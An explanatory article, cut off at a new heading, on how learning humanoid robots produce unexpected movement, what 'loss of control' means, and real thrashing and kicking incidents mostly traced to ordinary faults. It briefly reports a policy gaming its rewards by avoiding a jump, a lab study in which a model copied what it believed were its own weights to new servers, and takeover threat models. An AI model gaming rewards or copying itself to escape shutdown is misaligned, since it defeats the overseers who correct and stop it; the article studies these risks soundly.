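# When a robot does something nobody told it to do: loss of control, its warning signs, and how it differs from escape

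## How a learning robot turns training into movement

A learning robot's movements come at least partly from a mathematical function that engineers fitted to data. Older robots mostly repeat motions that somebody wrote out in advance. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) writes that engineers used to program a robot to do a repetitive task and put it in a cage, and they could bound the risk because they knew the path of the arm. He contrasts this with the robots now moving into hospitals and homes, which run on foundation models (large networks like those behind chatbots) and work out what to do on the spot. These newer robots sometimes do things that nobody told them to do, and the people watching often disagree about what they saw.

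In an invented example, a company has trained a humanoid robot to move boxes from a pallet to a conveyor inside an area marked with yellow tape. One afternoon the robot puts down a box, turns, steps over the tape and walks towards the loading door. The technician calls it a bug. The shift supervisor, who pressed a button on the remote control and saw no effect, calls it a loss of control, meaning that nobody could direct or stop the machine. A driver waiting at the door thinks the robot wanted to get out. These accounts may be compatible, since the supervisor is describing what people could do about the robot, while the other two are guessing at a cause. Testing those guesses requires some knowledge of the several layers of hardware and software that produce a step, almost any of which could have sent the robot over the tape.

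### Motors, sensors and the joint loop

One example is the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid common in recent research. According to the *Unitree G1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, the robot's German distributor, the G1 is 1.27 metres tall, weighs about 35 kilograms and has 23 to 43 joint motors, depending on the version. Encoders measure the angle of each joint. A depth camera and a laser scanner measure the robot's surroundings.

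The surprises at this level come from wrong readings and weak or broken motors. In its *Precautions*, the manufacturer UBTECH tells users of its research humanoid not to cover the sensor areas on the head and torso, because doing so affects perception and control. Subtler errors build up with no visible damage. *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* (2025) reports that the same software performed differently from one run to the next on a G1. The paper attributes this to varying starting poses and to drift in the robot's estimate of its own position, which is why every test was repeated. If the box robot steers by such an estimate, two metres of drift would put the work area in the wrong place, and the robot would leave the taped area even though every other part worked as designed.

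Above the motors runs a fast feedback loop, usually a proportional-derivative or PD controller. It receives a target angle for each joint and computes a turning force:

torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × joint speed

The first term pulls the joint towards its target and the second damps the motion. In *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025), the G1's hip joints had Kp = 200 and Kd = 5, and the loop drove the motors 500 times a second. A hip at rest 0.1 radian (about six degrees) short of its target therefore gets 20 newton-metres of torque. If the hip is already moving towards the target at 2 radians a second, it gets 10. When the gains are too high or the readings arrive late, each correction overshoots and causes a bigger one, and the limb shakes or kicks. Two programs commanding the same joints at once can also make a G1 jitter. This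 motion can look violent, but it isn't directed at anything. The loop also tracks whatever target it receives, without checking whether the target is sensible.

A two-legged robot stays upright only if its joint targets keep its body over its feet, and on recent humanoids the controller that chooses those targets is often learned too. In *ADAPT* (2026), a walking controller on the G1 reads joint positions, joint speeds and a motion sensor, and 50 times a second outputs small offsets from a default pose, which the PD loop then tracks. A controller like this makes the robot step to catch its balance, so a shove, or letting go of a heavy box on one side, could set off several recovery steps in a row. From across the room, these might look like the robot walking away.

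### The learned policy

A policy is the learned function that turns a robot's sensor readings, and any instruction, into movements. The walking controller just described is a policy. Policies that handle objects are increasingly vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are built on a model trained on images and text. A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements.

Physical Intelligence published one such model, π0.5, for wheeled robots with two arms. According to *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), the model takes in camera images, the robot's configuration and a request such as putting the dishes in the sink. It outputs 50 sets of targets a second, each giving poses for the arms, grippers and torso and a speed for the base. Simple PD controllers track these targets with no further path planning or collision detection, so nothing after the network checks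 whether the robot's way is clear.

NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 is a VLA for humanoids that the company validated on robots including the G1. Its vision-language part interprets the scene and the instruction, and a second network turns the result and the live joint readings into motor commands (NVIDIA, 2026). In an earlier version, *GR00T N1* (2025), the first part ran 10 times a second and the second 120 times, so an arm could briefly keep moving based on an outdated view of the scene.

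Two kinds of training produce most of these policies. In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task and training adjusts the policy until its output resembles theirs. NVIDIA gives a small worked example, in which a simulated G1 stands at a shelf with an apple and a plate. A person in a virtual-reality headset steers the arms and moves the apple onto the plate, 400 times over several sessions. Each recording pairs head-camera images and joint positions with the commands that moved the robot, all under the sentence "move the apple to the plate". Training then adjusts the network in 20,000 small steps to reproduce those commands. Black and colleagues write the general aim as maximising the average, over all demonstrations, of

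log π(a | o, ℓ)

where a is the demonstrated action, o the sensor readings at that moment, ℓ the instruction, and π the probability that the policy gives to the action.

The formula measures how closely the robot's actions match the demonstrator's, not whether the apple ends up on the plate. A policy that scores well will usually move the apple, but it will also learn anything else the demonstrators regularly did. Suppose the people who trained the box robot ended each recording by walking it to a charger near the loading door. A policy fitted to those recordings could head for the door after the last box, because its training rewarded doing so.

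Reinforcement learning trains a robot with a score instead of a demonstration. The policy tries movements, a formula awards points for the results, and an algorithm makes the better-scoring movements more likely. *SafeGuard ASF* (2026) taught a G1 to walk this way by running 4,096 simulated copies at once. In simulated training, a fall usually ends the attempt. *GLoRI* (2026), which trained a G1 to follow whole-body motions, stopped an episode when the robot tilted by more than one radian, among other conditions. It also shoved the simulated robot at random so that the policy would learn to recover.

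Later rewards count for less than early ones. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the value of a reward falls by 1 per cent with each step into the future. If training uses the same 50 steps a second as the policy does on the robot, a reward one second away keeps about 60 per cent of its value and a reward ten seconds away keeps less than 1 per cent. Training of this sort barely rewards a walking policy for preparing for anything a minute away, so a long plan to reach the loading door would have to come from some other layer.

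Reinforcement learning produces behaviour that fits the rewards better than it fits what the designers wanted. *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* describes a policy that, with one setting of the rewards, avoided the jump it was supposed to perform because staying down collected more of the smaller rewards.

Training normally ends before the robot starts work. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* describes a policy that was moved from simulation onto the physical robot and trained no further. The G1 manual from MYBOTSHOP says the robot keeps improving from its own successes and errors, which fits the training stage better than a policy deployed this way. If a box robot with a fixed policy does something new on Tuesday, it is still running the same function as on Monday, so the change must come from the input, the hardware, another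 program, a person, or the random numbers that some policies use to generate a movement.

### What a narrow task limits

The phrase "trained for a narrow task" usually describes the last stage of training. NVIDIA trained its apple policy on 400 demonstrations of one task, but started from a model it had already trained on about 32,000 hours of real demonstrations and first-person human video, plus about 8,000 hours of simulation. Similarly, π0.5 was trained on about 400 hours of household data from roughly 100 homes, but 97.6 per cent of the examples in its first training phase came from other sources, such as other robots and the web.

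Narrow training limits what the robot can be expected to do well, but not what its motors can physically do, and it doesn't guarantee that movements from earlier training are gone. A robot that carries boxes has to be able to walk, and that ability also lets it walk past a line of tape. If it needs to stop at the tape, someone has to train it with examples of stopping there or add a separate mechanism that enforces the limit.

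Narrow training also doesn't limit which inputs the policy responds to. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that returns numbers for any image and any sentence, including those unlike anything in its training. π0.5 begins each short burst of movement from random numbers and refines them in ten passes, so it always ends with a movement to send to the arms. Standing still is one possible output among many, and training has to make it likely in the right circumstances. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested this by giving six trained VLAs an empty instruction while holding the starting scene fixed. The robot started to move in every episode with all six, and with five of them it often completed a task that nobody had named. Extra training to hold still on meaningless input stopped the robot from completing tasks on such input, but didn't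 reliably keep it motionless.

Something similar happens when the object of the task is missing. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a simulated test of table-top tasks, the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing that the policy had learned to pick up, and the arm still closed its gripper on the empty spot. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm moved in nearly the same way as it did with the real instruction. The scene was similar enough to the training scenes that the policy produced its usual movement.

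### Distribution shift

Engineers call a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it encounters in use distribution shift. This matters because the average in the imitation learning formula runs over the demonstrations, so training constrains the policy where there are demonstrations and only loosely elsewhere. A robot's own movements can also lead it into unfamiliar situations. Each movement changes the next camera image, so a slightly wrong movement produces an image slightly less like the recordings, and training then provides less guidance for the next movement.

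How much a change in the scene or instruction lowers a robot's success rate depends on whether the task now requires a different movement. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested the robot models π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 on the LIBERO-PRO tasks. Both did better when the correct movement stayed the same, as with a reworded instruction. When objects swapped places or the request named a new target, and the task therefore required a different movement, success rates fell at least 42 percentage points below those in familiar scenes. Chen and colleagues also trained a physical arm, which succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts when objects were in positions absent from its training. It succeeded in 35 of 40 after they changed the training method and included demonstrations in which the same instruction required different movements in different layouts, while keeping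 the total number of demonstrations the same. Since the arm could make the movements, the earlier failures had come from its training.

Training in simulation adds another distribution shift, because the simulation doesn't fully match the physical world. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) call this mismatch the "reality gap" in *Embodied AI*, a review of policy for AI in physical machines, and count it among the sources of accidental harm. Developers usually address it by varying the simulation widely enough that real conditions fall within the range. *SafeGuard ASF* varied the friction coefficient of the ground from 0.5 to 1.25, while *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* used 0.1 to 1.1. Both policies run on a G1, but a slick floor with a coefficient of 0.3 is within the training range of only the second. Determining whether a robot has met a distribution shift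 therefore requires checking its training records.

### The planner, the operator and the stop

Some robots have a planning layer above the movement policy, where a language model breaks a broad request into steps. π0.5 does both jobs with one network. Asked to clean a bedroom, it first writes a short subtask, such as picking up a pillow, then computes movements for that subtask. The movements depend on the subtask and the current images, not on the original request. If the planner writes the wrong subtask, the robot can do the wrong job competently, and onlookers may well find that harder to dismiss as a fault than a twitch. Black and colleagues report a mild case, in which the robot opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. NVIDIA's *Isaac GR00T N1.7* release notes list loss of coherence over long sequences of actions as a common failure. In the warehouse, a planner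 that wrote "go to the door" after the last box would be enough to explain the walk. If the robot stores its planner's text, somebody could look for that line.

The movement may also have come from a person. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance. Robot makers depend on this for training data. *GR00T N1* notes that each real robot recording typically needs a human operator, and reports that its team had collected 88 hours of its own. People also routinely drive robots this way. The G1's hand-held remote works at more than 100 metres in the open, so the operator may be too far away for onlookers to notice. Onlookers who don't know about the operator can mistake a wrong button press, a misjudged distance or a deliberate command for the robot's own decision.

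The last layer is the emergency stop, which overrules the others by halting the machine's motion independently of its learned software. Barez argues for a physical brake of this kind that works when the AI fails. Current humanoids come close to this in different ways. On the G1, for example, pressing two buttons on the remote puts the joints into damping mode, and the robot sinks to the ground. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop and Recovery Procedures*, written for a legged robot with a stop button on its back, explains that in this state the joints resist being moved and accept no commands. In the PD formula, this amounts to setting Kp to zero and keeping Kd, so the policy's targets no longer have any effect.

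UBTECH provides two ways to stop its robot in an emergency. A key on the remote stiffens all the joints, and if that does not work in time, a button on the robot's back cuts the power. The button is needed because the key relies on a radio link and on software that receives the signal, and either can fail while the policy is behaving normally. The button avoids the radio but requires somebody to reach the back of a moving machine. UBTECH also warns that a stopped robot falls over, because a biped needs active balance to stay upright. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* describes tests in which the G1 stayed tethered to an overhead frame.

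The supervisor's button could therefore have failed because of a flat battery in the remote, a blocked signal or a wrong key. None of these would explain why the robot walked towards the door.

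## What it means to lose control of a physical machine

Whether anybody lost control of the box robot depends partly on who is describing it. The shift supervisor pressed a button and the robot kept walking, so the supervisor seems to have lost control. An engineer who read the robot's records might disagree if every joint had followed its target and the robot had kept its balance all the way to the door, because that is what control means to somebody who designs joint loops. A government adviser on AI risk might think both were using "loss of control" loosely, because in that field it often means a catastrophe that nobody can reverse.

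### Three meanings of one phrase

Engineers generally use "loss of control" to mean motion that departs from the commanded path. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, surveyed the term's use in several industries. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flightpath, and in the car industry that a vehicle rotates away from the path its driver intended. The controls may still be working, as when a car slides on ice while its driver steers and brakes.

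Operators say they have lost control of a machine when it no longer responds to them. Stix and colleagues found the same meaning in aviation, where it applies to remote pilots who cannot command their unmanned aircraft. Such an aircraft may still be flying straight and level. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models similarly defines loss of control as the risk from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the code's full list of possible sources of this risk, which includes misalignment with human intent, deception and self-replication. A severed cable isn't on the list, but it could leave an operator just as unable to control a machine. From here on, "loss of control" without further qualification means, as it does for operators, that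 the people responsible for a machine can no longer direct, stop or correct it.

The catastrophic meaning comes from debates about the most capable AI systems. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The first edition (2025) used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left it unclear whether cases where recovery is possible but very costly would count. The second edition's wording includes those cases.

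Bengio and colleagues distinguish these scenarios from the unintended behaviour of present systems. They say the scenarios would require an AI system that is able to undermine human control, has a propensity to do so, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. The box robot falls far short of this, since warehouse staff could probably stop it by shutting the loading door.

### Smooth motion and working stops

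A machine can be out of control in the engineer's sense but not the operator's, as when it moves wildly but someone can still stop it. The reverse is true when it moves steadily but nobody can stop it. The four robots in this table are invented, but real humanoids can have the same kinds of faults.

| | People can stop it | People cannot stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **Motion follows the commanded path** | A humanoid carries a box to the conveyor and halts when the supervisor presses stop. | A humanoid walks smoothly out of its work area. The remote is dead and nobody can reach the robot in time. |
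| **Motion departs from the commanded path** | A humanoid shakes because two programs are commanding the same joints. An engineer cuts the power. | A humanoid thrashes because its joint gains are too high. The radio link is down, and its arms keep people away from the button on its back. |

Only the walking robot is beyond anyone's command, but onlookers would probably call the shaking robot out of control and assume the walking one is doing its job. A video usually shows whether a robot is moving steadily but rarely shows whether people could have stopped it, because that depends on who tried, what device they used, and whether the signal reached the robot.

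"Commanded path" is also ambiguous for a learning robot, because commands pass through several layers. An engineer who compares joint angles with joint targets checks only the last layer, the joint loop. For the robot that walked out of its work area, this comparison would show no error, because the joints did what the policy commanded. The engineer would see the departure only by comparing the policy's output with what the supervisor asked for.

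### What being in control requires

Much of the writing on loss of control leaves the term "control" undefined. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, or a fair lottery, because no method wins it reliably.

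Chin and colleagues define control in terms of a goal and a system that somebody uses to reach it. The goal must be plausible, and the system must be able to achieve it reliably. The supervisor's system consists of the robot, its remote, the tape and the technician. The supervisor may be in control of getting the pallet emptied by six o'clock but not of keeping the robot inside the tape. Chin and colleagues conclude that any claim about control has to specify who has it and at what level. For example, if a teleoperator in another building is steering the robot towards the door, the teleoperator is in control of it and the supervisor on the floor is not.

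Chin and colleagues give four requirements for being in control, and each can fail around a robot.

For a robot to be under control, somebody must be able to set and change its goals. An operator who collapses at the controls can do neither. A healthy operator may also be unable to change what the robot is doing if its policy barely responds to instructions, as happened with the simulated arm in the LIBERO-PRO tests. The operator of such an arm might be able to switch it off but could not give it a different job.

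Control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A robot contains such loops, and the people around it form another when a supervisor sees the robot cross the tape, decides that this is wrong and presses a button. Either loop can break at any stage. Sensing fails when the robot's estimate of its position drifts, or when the supervisor is looking the other way. Chin and colleagues give the case of Air France Flight 447, whose crew lost control after ice blocked the airspeed sensors. Deciding fails when the robot's software misreads a good image, or when a supervisor with several alarms sounding can't choose between them. Acting fails when a brake breaks or the right command arrives too late. A loop can also fail when every component works. Chin and colleagues give the example of a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker, where the system amplifies its own output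 until it howls. The control loop for a robot's joint can amplify its own movements in much the same way if its sensor readings arrive late.

The system also needs enough variety in its responses to handle the conditions it meets. The idea comes from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, and the standard illustration is a heating system, which fails if it is too weak for a blizzard or if it measures the temperature only once a year. Chin and colleagues separate what a system could do (intrinsic variety) from what it will do (effective variety). A humanoid's legs may be quick and strong enough to keep it upright on a slick floor, but a policy that never encountered so little friction in training may not produce the necessary steps. People can lack variety too. If a robot walks at one metre a second, a supervisor who glances over every three minutes would miss 180 metres of walking between glances.

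Finally, the goals of the parts must serve the goals of the whole. Chin and colleagues describe a driver who steals the truck and its cargo. The truck works and the driver controls it, but the delivery company has lost control of the delivery. A box robot that had picked up a habit of walking to its charger would be a mild version of this. But Chin and colleagues use "misalignment" to cover more than learned goals. They also cite NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, which was lost because a piece of ground software did not use metric units. Most engineers would call that a bug. A unit error in the box robot's map could also send it over the tape, so a subsystem that works against its owner's goal hasn't necessarily learned a goal of its own.

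Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements overlap. They attribute the loss of the space shuttle Challenger both to a lack of variety, because a rubber seal could not cope with the cold, and to misalignment, because the goal of launching quickly conflicted with the goal of launching safely. Their scheme therefore works better as a checklist of possible causes than as a way to identify a single cause.

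Control can also apply to a task as well as to a machine. If a robot wanders off and staff finish the pallet by hand, the company has lost control of the robot but kept control of its delivery. If a robot stops whenever it is told to but can't lift a box, the company has kept control of the robot but lost control of the delivery. Only the first case is a loss of control in the operator's sense.

### How bad, and for how long

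Stix and colleagues grade incidents by severity, which is how many people an incident affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Interrupting the harm includes both preventing the AI system from doing anything further and halting what it has already set in motion. They compare halting what is already in motion to stopping a row of dominoes halfway, as opposed to standing the fallen ones up again. If a robot knocks into a stack of pallets, switching it off prevents it from doing anything further but doesn't stop the pallets from falling.

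They arrived at their grades by reviewing 130 works, in which they found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Twelve were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost, which they used as a stand-in for both severity and persistence. The results fall into three grades:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and containing it is difficult and possibly very expensive but can be done.
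- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is a cost of about 1.4 billion dollars. This figure is adjusted for inflation from a 2011 United States risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost a billion dollars or more. All twelve scenarios were above the line. Eight were bounded loss of control and four were strict.

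To see where a thrashing humanoid belongs, suppose that it destroys itself, damages a conveyor and injures a worker, at a total cost of one million dollars. Stix and colleagues place costs on a scale from 0 to 100 with the formula

score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

which gives 0 for one dollar and 100 for 550 trillion. The humanoid scores 41 and the dividing line is at 62. Because the scale is logarithmic, that gap of 21 points represents a factor of 1,400. The incident is a deviation, and it would still be one if the worker had died.

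For a single robot, it is more informative to rate severity and persistence separately than to use one cost figure for both. Stix and colleagues concede that cost may not be the perfect proxy and invite better measures. A humanoid that breaks someone's arm in the first half-second and then shuts down causes severe harm to that person but doesn't persist. One that paces around a locked, empty hall for an hour is more persistent and harms nobody. On separate scales, the thrashing humanoid rates high on severity for anyone within reach, low for everybody else, and usually low on persistence.

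Circumstances could move a robot up the scale. A faulty software update might make thousands of identical machines fail on the same morning, or a single machine might be working beside the controls of a power station. Stix and colleagues emphasize where an AI system is deployed and what it has access to, and by that standard the same thrashing robot poses a different risk in a warehouse than in a substation.

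### Is every malfunction a loss of control?

Some official definitions of loss of control are so broad that they could cover any machine that does the wrong thing. A US bill introduced by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal includes an AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, that includes a robot that drops a box. Stix and colleagues note that the European code's phrase "reliably direct" could be stretched in the same way. It might apply to a coding assistant that deleted a database after being told to change nothing, or to a shopping assistant that bought something when its user had only asked for the cheapest option.

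They warn that using the term so broadly would make people sceptical of the serious cases, so they leave deviations out of loss of control altogether. They argue that the European code must have intended something similar, because it classes loss of control as a systemic risk with a significant effect on the Union's market, and because none of the concrete scenarios they found is as small as a deviation. Gruetzemacher (2026) also limits the term to catastrophic cases in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, which plans responses to disasters, but notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition.

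A threshold of this kind makes sense for deciding what a national government should prepare for, but it works badly as a description of a machine. Suppose two identical robots keep walking for a minute after their supervisors press stop. One crosses an empty yard, while the other crosses a motorway and causes a pile-up. The supervisors were equally helpless, but a definition based on damage would treat the two cases differently because of the traffic.

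Chin and colleagues, by contrast, accept that people lose some control all the time, often without harm. A truck driver might skid on a wet road, recover and arrive on time. This view is consistent, but it means the phrase "loss of control" conveys little by itself, so they insist on specifying who lost control of what.

The operator's meaning of losing control avoids most of the problem, because it depends on whether the means of control worked, not on whether the robot did something unwanted. Most malfunctions are not losses of control in this sense. A robot that drops a box or steps over the tape, but stops at the first command, has malfunctioned while still under control.

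Some cases are borderline. No machine stops instantly, so every machine is beyond control for a fraction of a second, and a sensible test is whether people could act before the harm occurred. A working stop button is also of little use if nobody is watching the robot. And people may lose one form of control while keeping another, as when a robot ignores steering commands but still responds to the stop button. In such cases, a plain description such as "The robot accepted no commands from the remote for forty seconds, until the technician cut the power" is more useful than an argument about whether the event was a loss of control.

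### What a body changes

Robots can do damage faster than people can intervene. A supervisor might need a second and a half to notice a problem, decide what to do and press a button. In that time, at the rates given earlier, a walking policy sends 75 sets of targets and the joint loop makes 750 corrections. A robot walking at one metre a second would cover a metre and a half, which a supervisor might tolerate, but a thrashing arm could hit somebody several times. Protection against failures this fast has to be automatic, such as a limit on torque or a switch that trips when a joint moves too quickly. Gruetzemacher applies the same principle on a much larger scale, recommending circuit-breakers for accidental losses of control and comparing them to the automatic halts on stock exchanges and the emergency shutdown systems of nuclear reactors.

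The forces come from the same joint loop that holds the robot up. With the G1 hip setting given earlier (Kp = 200), a single wrong target, one radian from the actual angle, makes the loop command 200 newton-metres of torque, and the motor supplies as much of that as it can. At the end of a leg 0.6 metres long, the full torque would produce a force of about 330 newtons, nearly the weight of the whole robot. Nobody can undo a blow to the head the way an office can often restore a deleted database from a backup.

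Stopping the machine can be dangerous, because a biped without power falls over. If the centre of mass of a 35-kilogram humanoid drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 170 joules, as much as a ten-kilogram sack dropped from 1.75 metres. A supervisor with a working stop button might hesitate to use it while the robot is on a staircase or leaning over a patient. In Chin and colleagues' terms, this is a shortage of variety, because the only available response creates a new hazard. A robot that could also sit down on command would give its operator more control.

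In other respects a body makes control easier to recover. Bengio and colleagues list persistence among the capabilities that a catastrophic loss of control would require. Software can in principle persist by copying its code and model weights to new hardware, and in at least one laboratory study a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to new servers. A humanoid's policy is also a file, but copying it doesn't produce another robot. The robot is in one place, its battery runs out within hours, and people can shut it in a room. A robot arm bolted to a bench can't hurt anyone who steps out of its reach.

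These limits shorten a loss of control more than they reduce its severity, and they don't apply to every robot. A machine that docks itself at a charger or runs on mains power can keep going. The limits also do little to constrain software in a data centre that directs many robots, because disabling one body leaves the others working. Gruetzemacher counts autonomous robots among five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system outside human control might depend on, along with data centres, networks, factories and power supplies.

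### One state, several possible causes

Loss of control describes what people could do about a machine, not why it moved as it did. The cause could be an ordinary fault or a learned goal, so evidence that the supervisor could not stop the box robot doesn't favour the technician's explanation or the driver's.

Other writers make a similar distinction. Stix and colleagues name two triggers for loss of control: misalignment, in which an AI system's goals differ from what people intended, and pure malfunction, in which the system stops working as designed. They expect that malfunctions would remain even if misalignment were solved. Gruetzemacher divides incidents into adversarial ones, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental ones. His accidental category covers more than ordinary faults, since it includes many AI systems interacting too quickly for people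 to follow.

If the box robot leaves its area while the remote's battery is flat, the supervisor has lost control of it, whatever made it leave. Its position estimate may have drifted by two metres. Or the estimate may be accurate, and the robot may have learned from its demonstrators to head for the charger, whether or not that habit counts as a goal. With a fresh battery in the remote, the supervisor could stop the robot in both cases, though the drift or the habit would still be there.

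An explanation of such an incident therefore has to cover both why the robot moved as it did and why nobody could stop it. Sometimes one cause explains both. If the robot's main computer freezes while the joints keep repeating the last command, the robot keeps walking and no longer responds to radio commands. The two would also be connected if the robot did something that disabled its own stop, but that claim is much more specific and needs its own evidence.

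The two causes will often be unrelated. They don't have to arise at the same time, because a remote can sit dead in a drawer for weeks before anyone needs it and finds out. Stix and colleagues observe that it can be hard to pinpoint when control was lost. In the warehouse, the supervisor may have lost the ability to stop the robot days before it went anywhere it shouldn't.

The cause matters most after the robot has stopped. Gruetzemacher separates containing an AI system from removing the threat, because lifting the containment too early brings back the original conditions. Cutting the power stops the box robot whatever made it walk off. But if the robot has the charger habit, and the staff replace the battery in the remote, reload the pallet and switch the robot back on, it will probably head for the door again after the last box.

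## Ordinary faults that look like intention

The technician who calls the box robot's walk a bug is proposing an ordinary fault, meaning a cause in the engineered system or in how people used it. Between 2023 and 2026, several real machines kicked, grabbed or dragged somebody, or nearly did, and people proposed ordinary faults to explain almost all of these incidents. The explanations vary a lot in quality. The best uses second-by-second vehicle data and three weeks of simulations, while a popular explanation of one famous video comes from a YouTube channel.

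### A balance controller with no floor

A video that spread online in May 2025 shows a Unitree H1, a humanoid 1.8 metres tall, hanging from a frame in a Chinese factory and suddenly thrashing its limbs. Heise's *Malfunction* reports that the two engineers beside it dodged the blows. The robot's movements had shifted the frame, so one engineer repositioned it and then switched the robot off. Nobody was injured, but some commentators interpreted the movements as aggression.

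A common explanation is that a balance controller was running while the robot hung in the air. *A Unified and General Humanoid Whole-Body Controller for Fine-Grained Locomotion* (2025) describes a controller for the H1 that takes commands and, like the G1's walking controller, readings of the robot's own body. Such readings show that the robot is tilting, but not directly that a rope is holding it up.

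On the floor, the corrections work. If the robot tips forward, the controller swings one leg ahead of the body. The other foot presses against the floor, which absorbs the reaction, and the swinging foot lands and stops the fall. The next reading shows less tilt, so the next correction is smaller. In the air, the same controller can make things worse:

1. A tug on the rope tilts the torso slightly forward, and the motion sensor registers the tilt.
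2. The controller swings a leg forward, as it would to catch a fall.
3. The hip motor that pulls the leg up towards the torso also pulls the torso down towards the leg. With no foot on the floor to resist this, the torso tips further forward.
4. The swinging foot meets no ground. The next reading shows more tilt than the last one, so the controller commands a bigger movement.
5. The body also swings on its rope. A correction that arrives late can push it the way it is already moving, like a parent pushing a child on a swing.

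The movements grow until the motors reach their limits, something breaks or somebody cuts the power.

A simplified model shows why the floor matters so much. Suppose each correction removes a fixed share c of the tilt:

next tilt = (1 − c) × present tilt

If each correction removes half the tilt (c = 0.5), a tilt of 4 degrees shrinks to 2, then 1, then 0.5. If the robot is hanging and each correction adds half as much tilt again (c = −0.5), 4 degrees grows to 6, 9, 13.5 and about 20. The numbers are invented and a learned controller is more complicated, but the change of sign is enough to turn a steadying movement into thrashing. The sensor, motors and software could all be working as designed.

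The start-up procedure in MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree H1 User Manual* fits this account. The operator hangs the robot from a frame, powers it on, and lowers it until its feet touch the ground and its body is stable. The operator starts its walking and balancing mode only after that. But conflicting commands are another possible cause, because the H1's built-in motion program starts automatically and keeps sending commands unless a developer switches modes first.

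The evidence about what happened in May is thin. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* attributes the idea that the robot's software detected a fall to a YouTube channel called Chris Wabs. Unitree had not confirmed it, and New Atlas says the people nearby might instead have run a program that didn't execute as expected. heise says the cause was probably an error in the code, but gives no source for this and doesn't know which factory it was. Neither report cites the robot's logs or a repeat of the test. The mechanism is physically plausible, but the reports don't establish that it caused the robot's behavior in that factory.

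In a similar event two months later, in July 2025, another suspended humanoid thrashed until the crane holding it collapsed. Its handler, Cix Liv, explained that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground", as Dynamic Business' *How a humanoid robot had a meltdown during lab testing session* reports. This explanation is better evidence than an outsider's guess, because Liv's team had chosen the software. However, Liv had asked people to make the video go viral to help pay for repairs, and Dynamic Business leaves open whether the incident was a publicity stunt.

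Even the basic facts changed as the story spread. Dynamic Business and VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* identify the robot as an H1, while Futurism says it appears to be a G1. Fox News places the robot in a factory in China, where the May incident happened. Liv's explanation would be easy to test by limiting the motors to a safe force and running the same policy twice, first with the feet in the air and then on the floor. If Liv is right, the movements should grow only in the first run.

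### A person's own kick, a second later

Sometimes a robot's unexpected movement is copied from a person. On 25 December 2025 a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili posted a clip in which a man in a motion-capture suit practises kicks and punches beside a Unitree G1 robot. The robot copies him, ends up in front of him and kicks him in the groin. The poster described it as "an algorithm development experiment" and warned viewers that robots are dangerous (Malay Mail, 2025).

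The suit recorded the man's movements and a neural network turned them into the robot's. Futurism's *Man Operating Robot Accidentally Makes It Kick Him Directly in the Nutsack* reports that the robot followed about a second behind. A man walking at one metre a second would be a metre from where he kicked by the time the robot repeated the kick. The poster expected the delay to fall to as little as 0.1 seconds, which would reduce that distance to ten centimetres. If the system copied only the man's movements, it also could not account for where he was standing.

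Malay Mail says the man came too close. Notebookcheck says the robot missed one of his turns and then copied his next kick while facing the wrong way. Both accounts are compatible with the delay, and all three factors help explain why the kick hit him. *Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator* (Lam, 2025) reports Unitree's response that the buyer had developed the combat routine and that the company had supplied only the hardware. This response addresses who was responsible, a question in which Unitree has an interest, but doesn't explain the kick.

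The video is the best evidence that the robot was copying the man. The robot repeats his movements before the kick, and when he drops to his knees in pain, it does the same. If the robot had chosen to attack, that would not explain why it then copied his collapse. Recordings from the suit and the robot could show how much of the error came from the delay and how much from the missed turn, but none of these reports cites them. The man controlled the robot's movements but misjudged where it would make them.

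Viewers can easily miss an operator who isn't wearing a suit. In February 2025, an H1 robot at a Chinese festival lurched towards the crowd and nearly headbutted an elderly woman. In ScienceAlert, the researchers Carl Strathearn and Emilia Sobolewska say that the media wrongly blamed AI, and point out that people control H1s with a hand-held joystick. This makes an operator's mistake or a stumble more plausible than an attack, but they cite no operator statement or record of the commands. They place the festival in Taishan, in southern China, while VnExpress' *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?* places it in Tianjin, in the north.

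### Interference and the unexplained hug

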